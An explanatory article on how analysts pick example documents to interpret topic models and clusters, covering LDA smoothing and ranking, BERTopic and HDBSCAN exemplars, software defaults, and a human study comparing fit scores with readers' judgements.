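# Representative examples or random samples: how to show people what a topic or cluster contains

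## What is a topic or cluster, and why do people read examples to understand it?

Topic models and clustering algorithms sort large collections of items (news articles, court rulings, photographs, customer complaints) into groups without a predefined list of categories. The groups have numbers instead of names. To find out what group 17 is about, an analyst usually looks at its most distinctive words, opens a few of its documents and writes a short descriptive label for other people to see. A group can contain thousands of documents, too many to read, so someone, or a default setting in the software, has to choose a few. A different choice can lead to a different label.

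### Topic models

The standard topic model is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which Blei, Ng and Jordan (2003) introduced in *Latent Dirichlet Allocation*. In LDA, a topic is a probability distribution over the vocabulary. Every word has some probability in every topic, though for most words it is tiny. A document is a mixture of topics. *Topic Modeling and Digital Humanities*, Blei's essay for non-specialists, gives the example of a book on film propaganda and American politics, which LDA would represent as partly about politics and partly about film.

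Behind the model lies an imaginary recipe for producing text. For each document, draw a set of topic proportions from a Dirichlet distribution, whose draws are lists of proportions that sum to one. Then, for each word in the document, pick a topic at random according to those proportions, and pick a word at random according to that topic's probabilities. Word order plays no part. The chance of meeting word *w* at any given place in document *d* is therefore

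$$p(w \mid d) = \sum_k \theta_{dk}\,\beta_{kw}$$

where $\theta_{dk}$ is the share of topic *k* in the document and $\beta_{kw}$ is the probability of the word in that topic. Suppose a document is 60% one topic and 40% another, and "nurse" has a probability of 0.001 in the first and 0.03 in the second. Then "nurse" should make up about 1.3% of the document's words.

Nobody writes this way, but the recipe is useful because an algorithm can work backwards from the documents, searching for topics and proportions that explain them well. The analyst fixes the number of topics beforehand. Blei describes a trade-off in this search. It favours both topics that concentrate on few words and documents that draw on few topics, but more of one means less of the other. The compromise produces sets of words that tend to appear in the same documents, and such words are often about the same subject.

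### Clusters of embeddings

A newer method starts from embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a language model computes for a text. The numbers serve as coordinates, and texts with similar meanings lie close together. A clustering algorithm then groups nearby points.

Grootendorst (2022), in *BERTopic*, set out one version of this in steps. A pretrained language model embeds each document. A program called UMAP squeezes the embeddings into fewer dimensions, because in very high dimensions a point's nearest and farthest neighbours lie at almost the same distance and "close" stops meaning much. An algorithm called HDBSCAN finds the dense regions and leaves stray documents out as noise. Words come in only after that. BERTopic joins all the documents of a cluster into one long text and gives each word the weight

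$$W_{t,c} = \mathrm{tf}_{t,c}\cdot\log\left(1 + \frac{A}{\mathrm{tf}_t}\right)$$

where $\mathrm{tf}_{t,c}$ counts the word in this cluster, $\mathrm{tf}_t$ counts it across all clusters, and *A* is the average number of words per cluster. The words with the highest weights are common here and rarer elsewhere, and they serve as the cluster's keywords. K-means, an older and simpler algorithm, skips the search for dense regions and assigns each document to the nearest of *K* centres, each centre being the average of its members' embeddings.

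Most clustering methods put each document in only one group, while LDA treats it as a mixture of topics. In *Visualizing Topic Models*, Chaney and Blei fitted a 50-topic LDA model to 100,000 Wikipedia articles. The model represented the article on the Juris Doctor degree as about a third academia, a third law and a third other topics. Grootendorst acknowledges that real documents often contain several topics, and suggests using HDBSCAN's membership probabilities as a rough substitute for the mixture.

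### From a fit score to a label

Both methods give each document a fit score, a number for how strongly it belongs to a group. In LDA, the fit score is the topic's share of the document. For K-means, the standard choice is the similarity between the document's embedding and the cluster's centre, according to *PROXANN* (Hoyle, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues, 2025). Sorting a group's documents by fit score gives a ranked list. Chaney and Blei's topic pages put a list of the topic's words, ranked by probability, beside a list of its documents, ranked by topic share.

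None of these numbers has a meaning. Blei, Ng and Jordan called their hidden variables "topics" to help the reader's intuition, and said in a footnote that they made "no epistemological claims" about them beyond their use in representing probability distributions over words. Chaney and Blei point out that the name "topic model" is retrospective, since it was an empirical finding that people could interpret the topics.

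People can't always tell what a topic is about from its most probable words. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) took a topic's five most probable words, added a sixth that was improbable in that topic but probable in another, and asked eight online workers to spot the intruder. Given "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", most people pick "apple" at once. When the topic's own words don't belong together, people guess. Chang and colleagues ran the test on three kinds of topic model, fitted to New York Times and Wikipedia articles. The correlated topic model was generally the best at predicting unseen documents, but its topics did worst with human readers.

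That result is from 2009 and the models in it are even older, but statistical measures still don't reliably match readers' judgements. Hoyle and colleagues checked the most common automatic score for topics, which measures how strongly a topic's top words occur together. They found that it had essentially no relation to how well a model's fit scores matched people's judgements of the documents.

A person therefore has to supply a topic's meaning, and more than one is often plausible. Hoyle and colleagues imagine a topic in a collection of US legislation whose top words include "doctor", "medicine", "health" and "patient", and to which the Affordable Care Act strongly belongs. Drawing on earlier work by Ying and colleagues, they note that a model's output may plausibly be read as healthcare, which looks like the obvious label here, or as medical research, and that the two readings have quite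 different implications for a study. In a study of whether a drug company's donations change what politicians talk about, the choice of label determines whether the finding is about healthcare or medical research.

Their experiment produced milder cases of the same thing. For a topic with the top words "act, consumer, credit, employee, card", the labels ranged from "Labor Laws and Protections" to "Individual Protection Laws". Hoyle and colleagues reasonably regard such labels as consistent, but the second would also cover many laws that have nothing to do with work.

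Researchers vary in how much care they take with this step. *Educational Short Videos* (2026), a survey of the research literature on its subject, is at the careful end. It used a topic model to find 16 topics and OpenAI's models to help draft the labels. Two researchers then independently checked each label against the topic's 12 top terms, eight representative titles and the labels of neighbouring topics. The survey stresses that labelling could change a topic's wording but not its membership. This protects the groups from the labeller's preferences, but it also means that better wording cannot repair a mixed group. A publication counted towards a topic if the topic made up at least 15% of it, with a limit of three topics per publication, so the eight titles had to represent everything above a fairly low threshold.

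Gillings and Hardie (2022), in *The interpretation of topic models for scholarly analysis*, describe the typical way of interpreting topics as "eyeballing", a cursory and mostly unsystematic look at the top words. These words give limited evidence of what a topic contains. In one 200-topic model that *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* (2019) examines, it took 530 words to cover half the probability of the most likely topic, but usually only ten are displayed. *Words Alone*, an essay on topic models in the humanities, argues that topics may be less coherent than scholars assume and that the way scholars usually work prevents them from finding this out.

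The natural remedy is to read some of the documents, which show how the words are used, who uses them and what else appears with them. But a reader can read only ten or twenty documents, and the group may hold thousands.

### What the reader wants to know, and how to choose the examples

People need to know different things about a group, depending on how they will use it. Someone browsing an archive may only need to know what most of the documents are about. Someone who plans to report that 12% of complaints concern billing also needs to know the range of complaints in the group, because each one will be counted as a billing complaint even if it is about something else. An analyst who wants to use the label to sort new documents needs to know where the group ends, and so has to read the documents that barely fit and decide whether they belong.

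There are five common ways to choose what the reader sees:

- Top-ranked examples are the items with the highest fit scores in the group.
- A random sample consists of items drawn by chance from a stated set, each with a known probability of being drawn.
- A stratified sample takes items at random from each of several bands of the fit score, so that weak members appear as well as strong ones (Hoyle and colleagues chose their readers' examples this way).
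- Prototypes are real items, usually selected as a set, that stand for the common cases in the group.
- Criticisms are real items from the parts of the data that the prototypes represent badly.

The same choice comes up outside text analysis. Researchers who study the inside of neural networks try to interpret features. A feature is a neuron, or a direction in the network's internal activity, that responds to some inputs and not to others. Its activation serves as a fit score, and researchers often start with the inputs that activate it most to learn what it responds to. Engineers who audit a model look for slices, which are subsets of the data on which they suspect the model makes more errors than usual, such as photographs taken at night or questions written in dialect. Like any cluster, a slice found by an algorithm has no name, so an engineer has to look at some of its members to guess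 what they share.

Readers can guess wrong even when every example is a good one. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023), a survey of methods that explain a model through examples, mentions a viewer who sees two things that are both red and round. The viewer may think the model is responding to the colour when it is responding to the shape. An example that was red and square, or green and round, would help the viewer tell which it is, but a method that looks only for the closest matches isn't designed to look for such examples.

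### An invented cluster

A hypothetical cluster contains 1,000 news articles, of which 450 are about hospital funding, 450 are about hospital staffing, and 100 are about veterinary clinics. The veterinary articles are included because they also mention surgeons, patients and waiting rooms. The ten articles with the highest fit scores are all about funding. This is plausible because articles about hospital budgets also tend to mention wages and vacancies, which could place some of them nearer the middle of the cluster than an article about night shifts.

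| What the articles are about | Articles in the cluster | Articles in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital funding | 450 | 10 |
| Hospital staffing | 450 | 0 |
| Veterinary clinics | 100 | 0 |

A reader opens the top ten articles, finds budget deficits, a delayed building grant and a dispute over what insurers pay, and labels the group "hospital funding". Nothing she has read gives her reason to doubt the label. The examples are highly coherent, meaning that anyone would easily find one theme in them. But coherence describes only the ten articles she read, and the label's purity, the share of the whole group that matches it, is 45%.

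She is half right about the central theme, since funding is one of two subjects of equal size. She has learned nothing about the range of articles, and she does not know that some at the edge of the cluster are about veterinary practice. If she reports 1,000 articles on hospital funding, her figure will be more than double the true one. A colleague looking for coverage of nurse shortages will skip 450 relevant articles because the label mentions only funding.

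"Running hospitals" would be a better label, since it would fit 900 of the 1,000 articles. Only something like "medical care for people and animals" would fit them all, but it would describe the cluster less well because most people would expect pets throughout. Besides a label, the reader needs to know that the cluster contains veterinary articles, so that she can decide whether to mention them, remove them or accept them.

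The keywords might have given her a hint. BERTopic computes them from every article in a cluster, so "nurse" and "shift" could well appear next to "budget". But she might still have missed it. *Objectifying the Subjective* (2025) describes user studies in which people interpreting a topic anchored on a few salient words and adjusted their interpretation from there. If documents anchor readers in a similar way, someone who has just read ten articles about deficits will see the word "nurse" and think of the wage bill.

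## How are examples ranked by their fit to a topic model?

The reader of the hospital cluster saw only funding articles because she read from the top of a list sorted by fit score. To make such a list from a topic model, the software estimates how much of each document belongs to each topic, sorts the documents by their share of one topic, and displays the first *n*. The estimate depends on settings that are easy to overlook and can change which document ranks first.

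### Estimating a document's topic shares

A common way to estimate the shares is Gibbs sampling, which Griffiths and Steyvers (2004) used to fit LDA in *Finding scientific topics*. The algorithm first gives every word in the collection a random topic. Then it goes through the words one at a time and draws a new topic for each. In a textbook chapter, *Probabilistic Topic Models*, Steyvers and Griffiths explain that a topic is more likely to be drawn if the same word often has that topic elsewhere in the collection, and if many other words in the same document already have it. The word "operation" will tend to get a medical topic in an article about surgeons and a military topic in an article about troops. The software discards the first passes through the collection because they still reflect the random start. It can then estimate a document's shares from a later pass by counting how many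 of the document's words have each topic.

A document's share of a topic is then

$$\hat\theta_{dk} = \frac{n_{dk} + \alpha}{N_d + K\alpha}$$

where $n_{dk}$ is the number of words in document *d* that have topic *k*, $N_d$ is the total number of words in the document, *K* is the number of topics, and $\alpha$ is a setting of the Dirichlet distribution in LDA's recipe. Steyvers and Griffiths interpret $\alpha$ as a prior count. It is as if every document already contained $\alpha$ words on each topic before the software looked at it, which makes $K\alpha$ imaginary words in all.

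Without the imaginary words, the share would be $n_{dk}/N_d$. Since every topic gets the same number of them, they pull all of a document's shares towards $1/K$, which is 2% in a model with 50 topics. Their effect is small in a long document but can be large in a short one, which has fewer real words to outweigh them.

### A short document against a long one

Suppose a model has 50 topics, and either of two documents could be ranked first for one of them. One is a 20-word survey answer in which all 20 words are assigned to that topic. The other is a 500-word article in which 450 words are.

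Setting $\alpha = 0.1$ adds five imaginary words to each text. The survey answer then scores 20.1/25, or 0.80, and the article scores 450.1/505, or 0.89, so the article comes first. Setting $\alpha = 0.01$ adds only half an imaginary word. The survey answer then scores 20.01/20.5, or 0.98, and the article scores 450.01/500.5, or 0.90, so the survey answer comes first.

| Value of α | Survey answer (20 of 20 words) | Article (450 of 500 words) | Ranked first |
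|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.82 | Article |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.89 | Article |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.90 | Survey answer |

The two documents swap ranks at an $\alpha$ of about 0.048. An analyst could easily end up with any of the three values in the table. Steyvers and Griffiths recommend $\alpha = 50/K$, which is 1.0 here. The R package mallet defaults to a total of five imaginary words, or 0.1 per topic in a 50-topic model. That package is a wrapper for the Java program MALLET, and the sample code in MALLET's *topics devel* uses 0.01 per topic, though with 100 topics.

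At the highest of these values, no 20-word document can score above 0.30. A 500-word article with only a third of its words on the topic would rank above a 20-word survey answer entirely about that topic.

The table holds the word counts fixed, but in practice $\alpha$ also affects the counts, because the draws that assign words to topics depend on it. Suppose 19 of the survey answer's words already have the topic. In the draw for the last word, the odds of that topic over any unused topic start at 20 to 1 if $\alpha$ is 1.0, and at about 1,900 to 1 if $\alpha$ is 0.01. These odds then shift according to how well the word suits each topic. A low $\alpha$ thus makes it more likely that all the words of a short document end up in one topic, which raises the document's rank beyond the effect shown in the table.

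Some software lets the analyst change the order without fitting the model again. The help page *top.topic.words*, from an early version of another R package, lda, describes a function that lists a topic's top 20 documents and takes its own value of $\alpha$, 0.1 by default. Other software leaves out the smoothing. The mallet function that retrieves topic weights returns plain word counts by default. Sorted by those counts, the article ranks above the survey answer, 450 to 20, but a 5,000-word report with only a tenth of its words on the topic ranks above both. Dividing by length without smoothing gives 1.00 for the survey answer and 0.90 for the article, which puts the survey answer first again.

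Short documents also have noisier scores. If one word changes topic, the unsmoothed share moves by 5 percentage points in the survey answer and by 0.2 percentage points in the article. Steyvers and Griffiths warn that a few odd assignments in a single pass can distort a short document's topic shares. They advise averaging over several passes when comparing documents.

"Best fit" therefore depends on a document's length and the prior, as well as on what the document is about. Neither text is simply the better example, since the survey answer states the theme without distraction and the article shows it in context. But an analyst who chose $\alpha$ at all probably did so to get good topics, without considering which quotations would rank first. When document lengths vary widely, it would be safer to rank documents within bands of similar length, or to split the long ones before fitting the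 model.

### Other fit scores

For clusters of embeddings, the simplest fit score is closeness to the centre, usually computed as the cosine similarity

$$s(d) = \frac{x_d \cdot c}{\lVert x_d\rVert\,\lVert c\rVert}$$

where $x_d$ is the document's embedding and *c* is the average embedding of the cluster. It is 1 when the two point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. No word count enters the formula, so the reversal in the survey example cannot happen in the same way. The weakness of this score is the centre itself. In a round, compact cluster, the average lies among typical documents. In a crescent-shaped cluster, or one made of two dense groups with a gap between them, it lies where there are few documents or none. The top of the list then consists of whatever happens to be nearest to an empty spot, such as articles that mention both subjects in passing.

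HDBSCAN, which looks for dense regions, can score documents without using a cluster centre. It gradually raises the density that a group of points must have to count as a cluster. Points at the edge drop out early, and points in the densest parts last longest. An irregular cluster breaks into smaller ones along the way. The Python package hdbscan gives each document a membership strength that reflects how long it lasts. It also picks out the most representative points, which it calls exemplars. There are usually several per cluster because, according to hdbscan's *API Reference*, clusters of arbitrary shape cannot have a single exemplar.

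To find a cluster's exemplars, hdbscan pools the longest-lasting points from each of the cluster's smallest subclusters, so that every subcluster is represented and not just the most persistent one. If funding, staffing and veterinary articles formed separate dense patches in the hospital cluster, all three subjects would have exemplars, whether a subject made up 45% of the cluster or 10%. The reader would learn that the cluster contains veterinary articles but not how many. A very rare subject would still be missing, since by default hdbscan does not count a group of fewer than five points as a cluster.

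A third kind of score goes back to comparing words. BERTopic builds its clusters from embeddings, but it chooses representative documents by vocabulary. It gives the words of each document the same kind of weights that produce the cluster's keywords, then computes the cosine similarity between the document's weights and the cluster's. An article full of the cluster's distinctive words therefore scores higher than one on the same subject in different words, even if the second article's embedding lies at the very centre. Because the documents are chosen for their resemblance to the keywords, they are poor evidence of whether the keywords give a misleading picture of the cluster.

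### What current tools show by default

Many analysts will see whatever their software shows them, so the defaults matter.

The R package stm fits structural topic models, which are related to LDA but can also use facts about each document, such as its author or date. *Structural Topic Model* (Roberts, Stewart and Tingley, 2025) lists three functions for summarising a fitted model in the September 2025 release, including findThoughts, which displays documents. According to stm's *Find Thoughts*, the function by default returns the three documents with the highest estimated share of the topic, with no minimum share. If a topic never accounts for more than 15% of any document, the function will still return three documents, each at least 85% about something else. The analyst can set a minimum or filter by other facts about the documents. One example in the documentation selects only responses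 that come from the treated group in an experiment and have a share above 20% for a second topic.

BERTopic also keeps three documents per topic. To find them, it makes 500 random draws with replacement from the topic's documents and scores only the documents drawn. In a topic of 1,000 documents, 500 draws reach about 390 different documents, so the best-fitting document has a 61% chance of never being scored. In a topic of 10,000, the chance is about 95%. This hardly matters for finding the theme, since the best of 390 documents will usually be much like the best of 1,000. But an analyst who describes the three documents in a paper as the best-fitting ones may well be wrong. The procedure is described as approximate in the source code.

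Toponymy is a Python library that uses a language model to name clusters and includes exemplars in the prompt. According to Toponymy's *Main Classes*, the main command defaults to eight exemplars chosen by a method called "central", but the function that prepares exemplars for a single layer of clusters defaults to "facility location" when called directly. A methods section should therefore name the selection method as well as the library. It should also give the version, since Toponymy is still in beta and its interface may change.

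The central method takes documents close to the cluster's centre and then selects a varied set from them. Facility location chooses exemplars to keep every document close to at least one of them, so some must come from the outer parts of the cluster. The Toponymy tutorial *Exemplar Text Selection* runs both methods, along with saturated coverage and random sampling, on 35,227 machine learning papers. Toponymy sorted the papers into 16 broad clusters, and each method picked eight titles from each cluster.

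For a cluster about polynomials and linear algebra, the lists from all four methods gave much the same impression. Another cluster looked quite different depending on the method. The central method chose titles such as "Beyond L2-Loss Functions for Learning Sparse Models" and "Noisy Matrix Completion under Sparse Factor Models", which suggest a cluster about high-dimensional statistics. Saturated coverage gave a similar impression. The random draw included a paper on random forests, one on image classification and one on ranking predictors without labelled data. A further 32 random titles were just as mixed, and the tutorial concludes that the cluster is probably about classical machine learning in general. A plot of the cluster shows several branches spreading out from the middle, which may explain the difference. The central method and saturated coverage mostly chose papers near the middle,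 while facility location picked some from the branches.

This demonstration used one dataset, and someone compared the lists of titles by eye, so it can't show how often the choice matters. But a language model that saw only the central titles could easily have named the second cluster "sparse statistical estimation", much as the reader of the hospital cluster chose "hospital funding".

### The case for ranking

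One good reason to show the highest-ranked documents first is that readers find the theme quickly. If 90% of a document belongs to one topic, nearly every sentence is relevant, and three or four such documents may be enough to suggest a label. This assumes that people would agree with the model's high scores, which needs its own evidence.

Documents with low scores, by contrast, can make the theme hard to see. In a 500-word article with a 5% share of a topic, about 25 words are assigned to that topic, and the reader does not know which ones. She will notice what the other 475 words are about. If most documents in her sample are like this, she may label the topic with the theme of other topics that appear in them.

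LDA makes this problem worse for anyone who would prefer to sample at random, because the imaginary words give every document a small share of every topic. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and 50 topics, a 500-word article with no words on a topic still has a 0.02% share of it. A ranked list needs no threshold, but an analyst who wants a random sample of a topic's documents must first decide what share is enough to count as one of them, and that decision affects everything she will see.

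Ranking also means that the analyst doesn't choose the quotations herself. An analyst who picks three vivid documents out of hundreds for a paper may pick them because they suit the argument. If she prints the three documents with the highest shares instead, anyone with the same model and collection can check that she did. BERTopic's random draws can be checked too, because the software starts them from a fixed number and they come out the same each time.

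This is a real advantage, but it covers only the last step. UMAP, the program that compresses embeddings for BERTopic, has a random element, so a second run on the same documents may produce different clusters. BERTopic's documentation recommends reusing saved embeddings to run it several times "until you find the topics that suit you best". LDA also varies between runs. Steyvers and Griffiths twice fitted 100 topics to the same 37,651 passages from educational texts, using different random starts. Many topics reappeared. The worst-matched pair were both about money, but one had "gold", "poor" and "rich" among its top words and the other had "bank", "income" and "tax". The same ranking rule would presumably have produced different quotations for them. An analyst who is free to choose the run, the number of topics and the filters still has a good deal of influence over which documents rank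 highest, unless she makes those choices before seeing the documents.

Ranking also helps readers reject topics. The top-ranked documents are the ones the model ties most closely to the topic, so a reader who finds no common theme in them has good reason, after reading very little, to doubt that the topic has one. Finding a common theme in them is much weaker evidence that the topic as a whole shares it.

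A ranked list may be all that people need when they are browsing for something worth reading. Chaney and Blei asked seven people for their impressions of a Wikipedia browser built around such lists. All seven valued seeing the collection's overall structure together with the articles, and six said they had discovered connections they would have missed in ordinary Wikipedia. But nobody tried a version with a different selection of articles, so it isn't clear how much the ranking contributed.

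### Duplicates, and how common the examples are

The formula scores each document without regard to what is already on the list. Two copies of a text have the same length and almost the same word counts, so they get almost the same score and appear next to each other. If ten newspapers print the same agency report about a hospital's deficit, and it fits the topic best, all ten top examples will be copies of that report. Texts that share a template, such as press releases or form letters, cause a milder version of the problem.

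There is a standard remedy called maximal marginal relevance. It builds the list one document at a time, and at each step picks the document *d* with the highest value of

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{sim}(d,\text{topic}) \;-\; \lambda \max_{s \in S}\mathrm{sim}(d,s)$$

where *S* is the set of documents already on the list and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the weight on variety. Say that the list has one article so far. A near-copy of it has a similarity of 0.78 to the topic and 0.99 to the article. Another candidate has a similarity of 0.70 to the topic and only 0.40 to the article. With $\lambda = 0.3$ the near-copy gets 0.25 and the other candidate gets 0.37, so the list gains a new article and not a second copy. BERTopic includes this method but leaves it off unless the analyst asks for it. Toponymy's central method always looks for variety, but only among documents near the centre. That removes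 most repetition and still leaves the branches of a cluster unread.

Even when the examples are varied, a ranked list doesn't show how common its contents are. For example, two topics could have identical top tens, with every document having a share of about 90%. In one topic, the eleventh document might have a share of 8% and the rest even less, while in the other, 3,000 more documents have shares above 80%. A reader who sees only the top ten would be equally justified in calling either topic a major theme of the collection.

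Chaney and Blei's browser has a separate number for this, which they call a topic's presence. It is the sum of the topic's shares over all documents,

$$p_k = \sum_d \theta_{dk}$$

and it determines the order of topics on the overview page. In the Wikipedia model, a topic with the top words "household", "population" and "female" had a large presence, which made sense to them because Wikipedia has so many articles about individual towns. Presence is a good measure of how much of a collection a topic takes up. It can't show whether the top documents are typical of the topic, because very different patterns add up to the same sum. A hundred documents with a share of 90% have a presence of 90, and so do 900 documents with a share of 10%. In the first case the top ten are probably a fair guide to the rest. In the second, the topic may be no more than a way of talking that turns up briefly in documents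 about other things, and a handful of unusual documents could head the list.

It would be easy to print the topic's share of each document next to the document's title, along with the number of documents above 50%, 20% and 5%. Readers could then see how quickly the share falls after the examples, but they would have to read some of the lower-ranked documents to learn what those are about.

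## Does a high fit score mean that readers see a good example?

Hoyle and colleagues tested fit scores against people's judgements by having readers rate documents from all along the ranking. Their procedure, ProxAnn, copies what an analyst does with a topic model, which is to work out a category from a few documents and then apply it to others. It has three steps:

1. The reader sees seven exemplar documents and the topic's 15 top words, and writes a label for the category they suggest.
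2. The reader sees seven more documents, one at a time and in random order, and rates how well each fits that category, from 1 (it doesn't) to 5 (it does). These seven cover the range of fit scores evenly, and one of them always has a score near zero.
3. The reader ranks the same seven documents by how well they represent the category.

The readers worked on two collections, 14,000 Wikipedia articles and 32,000 summaries of bills from the US Congress. Three models had divided each collection into topics: LDA in its MALLET version, BERTopic, and CTM, a neural topic model that also uses embeddings. Hoyle and colleagues picked topics at random from one model and took the most similar topics from the other two, giving eight topics from each model for each collection, or 48 in all. They recruited at least four people for each topic through the website Prolific and dropped anyone who failed the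 attention checks, which left at least three per topic.

### Do readers agree with one another?

If readers can't agree on which documents fit a topic, a fit score has little shared judgment to match. Hoyle and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 when readers agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance.

| Topics from | Agreement on ratings (α) | Agreement on rankings (α) |
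|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, MALLET | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Wikipedia, CTM | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Wikipedia, BERTopic | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Bills, MALLET | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| Bills, CTM | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Bills, BERTopic | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Pilot study, real Wikipedia categories | 0.80 | 0.86 |

In the pilot study, six of the groups were real Wikipedia categories rather than model output. Agreement on these was high, which suggests that people understood the task and that low agreement elsewhere is mostly due to the topics. All the figures may be somewhat higher than they would be for analysts working alone, because readers were told to give the answers they thought most other people would agree with, and earned a $1.50 bonus if their rankings came close to the average.

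Readers also didn't agree at all on some topics, which the averages don't show. For one BERTopic topic about education bills, α was −0.16, slightly worse than chance. One reader labelled it "K-12 federal education legislation", while another's label included education after high school. A bill to support community colleges had the maximum fit score of 1.00. It is a good example of the second reader's category but a bad example of the first's, so no fit score could have been right for both.

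### Do the scores agree with the readers?

Hoyle and colleagues used Kendall's τ to compare a reader's ranking of documents with the model's ranking by fit score. Seven documents make 21 pairs. If there are no ties, τ is the number of pairs that are in the same order in both rankings, minus the number in opposite orders, divided by 21. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for a complete reversal.

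On Wikipedia, the fit scores generally matched the readers' judgments, but less closely than those judgments matched one another. MALLET's scores matched best, followed by CTM's and then BERTopic's. On the bills, CTM's scores matched best. Several BERTopic topics had negative correlations, so readers tended to find their higher-scoring documents a worse fit. MALLET is about 20 years old, and its result on Wikipedia shows that a newer method doesn't necessarily give a better ranking.

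BERTopic is at a disadvantage in this test because it can only approximate a mixture of topics. Hoyle and colleagues also tried a yes-or-no version, based on whether a reader had rated the document 4 or 5 and whether the model ranked the topic first for that document. BERTopic tended to do better on this version, so its clusters may be sound even when the documents within them are poorly ordered.

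A BERTopic topic on alcohol bills shows what can go wrong with the order:

| What the bill is about | Fit score | Readers' average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Lower tax on beer | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Tax treatment of ageing spirits | 1.00 | 4.75 |
| Definition of hard cider | 0.38 | 4.75 |
| Lower tax on beer | 0.31 | 5.00 |
| Higher tax on small cigars | 0.28 | 2.00 |
| Lower tax on distilled spirits | 0.17 | 4.75 |
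| Medicare drug coverage | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The two bills at the top are good examples, but the order below them is unreliable. The bill on distilled spirits ranks below the one on cigars, so no cut-off would keep all the alcohol bills and exclude the cigar bill. Two bills that would both cut the tax on a barrel of beer from $18 to $9 score 1.00 and 0.31.

In a CTM topic on baseball, the scores were in a sensible order but didn't show where the topic ended. Four articles about professional players had shares from 0.74 down to 0.37, and every reader gave all four a 5. The next article, about a basketball player, had a share of 0.25 and an average rating of 1.3. Readers apparently judged only whether the article was about a baseball player, so a higher share among the four made no difference to their ratings. Barry Bonds, surely the best known of the four, had the lowest share, so an analyst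 looking for an example most people would recognise would have had to go some way down the list.

A high score can also mislead. A document's topic shares must add up to 1, so each share measures how well a topic fits relative to the model's other topics. Hoyle and colleagues found that MALLET sometimes gave a document a share of 1 for a topic because the model had no better topic for it. For example, if a collection of medical news includes an article about beekeeping and the model has no topic on farming or insects, it may assign the words "sting", "colony" and "treatment" to a topic on allergies. The article could then rank first in a topic it barely discusses.

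Their own example, an article on the pyjama shark, is less convincing. It had a share of 1.00 in a topic about sharks but an average rating of only 3.00, even though it is plainly about a shark. The table it comes from also gives identical ratings to both documents in every pair, so the 3.00 may be a copying error. The problem is still real, because it follows from the way shares add up.

### Which exemplars did the readers see?

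Hoyle and colleagues showed all their readers the same kind of exemplar, so they did not test top-ranked exemplars against random ones. The paper's main text calls the exemplars they used a stratified sample, but the appendix describes a weighted draw. The software sorts the documents by fit score and finds the "elbow", the point where the curve of scores bends most sharply. It discards everything below that point and draws at random from the rest, with each document's chance proportional to its score. A document with a score of 0.9 is three times as likely to be drawn as one with a score of 0.3, if both are above the elbow.

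They chose this method because Doogan and Buntine had noted that the top of the ranking can suggest too narrow a category. For example, a topic about gun control may look like a topic about banning AR-15 rifles. This also matters for interpreting the ratings. A reader who had seen only the seven highest-ranked documents might have written a narrower label and then given lower ratings to documents in the middle of the range. That would have made the fit scores look better even though the label was worse.

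Hoyle and colleagues also had language models do the three steps, to see whether a model could replace a reader. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, released in July 2024, had an estimated probability of between 0.56 and 0.71 of doing at least as well as a randomly chosen reader on a single document, depending on the task and collection. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, did much worse. In one case, GPT-4o mini disagreed with the readers because of how it had worded a label. It named the baseball topic "Major League Baseball Players and Achievements" and gave a little-known pitcher 3.2, while the human readers had all given him a 5. The method also replaces only one reader, so it can't show whether several readers would disagree, which is the clearest sign of a muddled topic.

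### Good examples compared with what?

The beekeeping article ranks first because the model has nothing to compare allergies with that would suit it better. Psychologists have proposed a definition of a good example that puts this comparison at the centre. Tenenbaum and Griffiths (2001), in *The Rational Basis of Representativeness*, define how representative an observation *d* is of a hypothesis *h* as

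$$R(d,h) = \log \frac{P(d \mid h)}{\sum_{h' \neq h} P(d \mid h')\,P(h' \mid \text{not } h)}$$

The numerator is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis *h* is true. The denominator is the observation's average probability under the alternatives, each weighted by how plausible it is if *h* is false. An observation is a good example if it is much more probable under *h* than under the alternatives on average.

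A fair coin produces HHHHH and HHTHT with the same probability, 1/32 or about 0.031, yet HHTHT seems more typical of a fair coin. Suppose there are two equally plausible alternatives, a two-headed coin and a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The two-headed coin always produces HHHHH and the weighted coin does so with probability 0.078, for an average of 0.54, so *R* is the logarithm of 0.031/0.54, or −2.85. The two-headed coin can't produce HHTHT and the weighted coin does so with probability 0.035, so the average is 0.017 and *R* is 0.59. HHHHH is a bad example of a fair coin because, on average, the alternatives explain it better.

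If the measure were applied to documents, it would favour those that belong to one group and no other. Topic shares already reflect how well a document fits one topic compared with the others, although only those in the model. A score based on closeness to a cluster's centre involves no such comparison. For example, an article about a hospital's budget may be near the centre of a hospital cluster and almost as near the centre of a public spending cluster, but its score in the hospital cluster uses only the first distance.

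The measure also applies to a set of examples, and here it leads somewhere less obvious. Tenenbaum and Griffiths showed 138 students drawings of 30 "widgets" that differed only in size, then asked how well three samples represented them on a scale from 1 to 10. Each sample had one widget of average size, one smaller and one larger. When the other two were almost the same size as the first, the average rating was 5.2. When they were one standard deviation away it was 7.1, and when they were 2.85 standard deviations away it was 6.9, which was not significantly different from 7.1. For a bell-shaped distribution, they derive

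$$R(X,h) = N\log S - \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\left[N(m-\mu)^2 + S\right]$$

plus a term that is the same for all samples of one size. Here *N* is the number of items in the sample, *m* is their mean and *S* is the sum of their squared distances from it, while $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the whole group. The value is highest when the sample has the same mean and the same variance as the group. With $\sigma = 1$, it comes to −15.9 for the narrow sample, 0.1 for the middle one and −7.9 for the broad one. That is the order in which the students rated them, though they thought much better of the broad sample than the formula would suggest.

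The same thing happened with birds. Another group of students had rated robins as more representative than the other birds in the study. But when 135 students judged sets of three, they gave three robins 5.1, a robin with an ostrich and a penguin 5.3, and a robin with an eagle and a seagull 6.3. The best individual examples did not make the best set. Like the three robins, the ten documents closest to a cluster's centre are a narrow sample by construction. However, these students already knew what a bird was, whereas the reader of a cluster has to work out an unknown category from the set.

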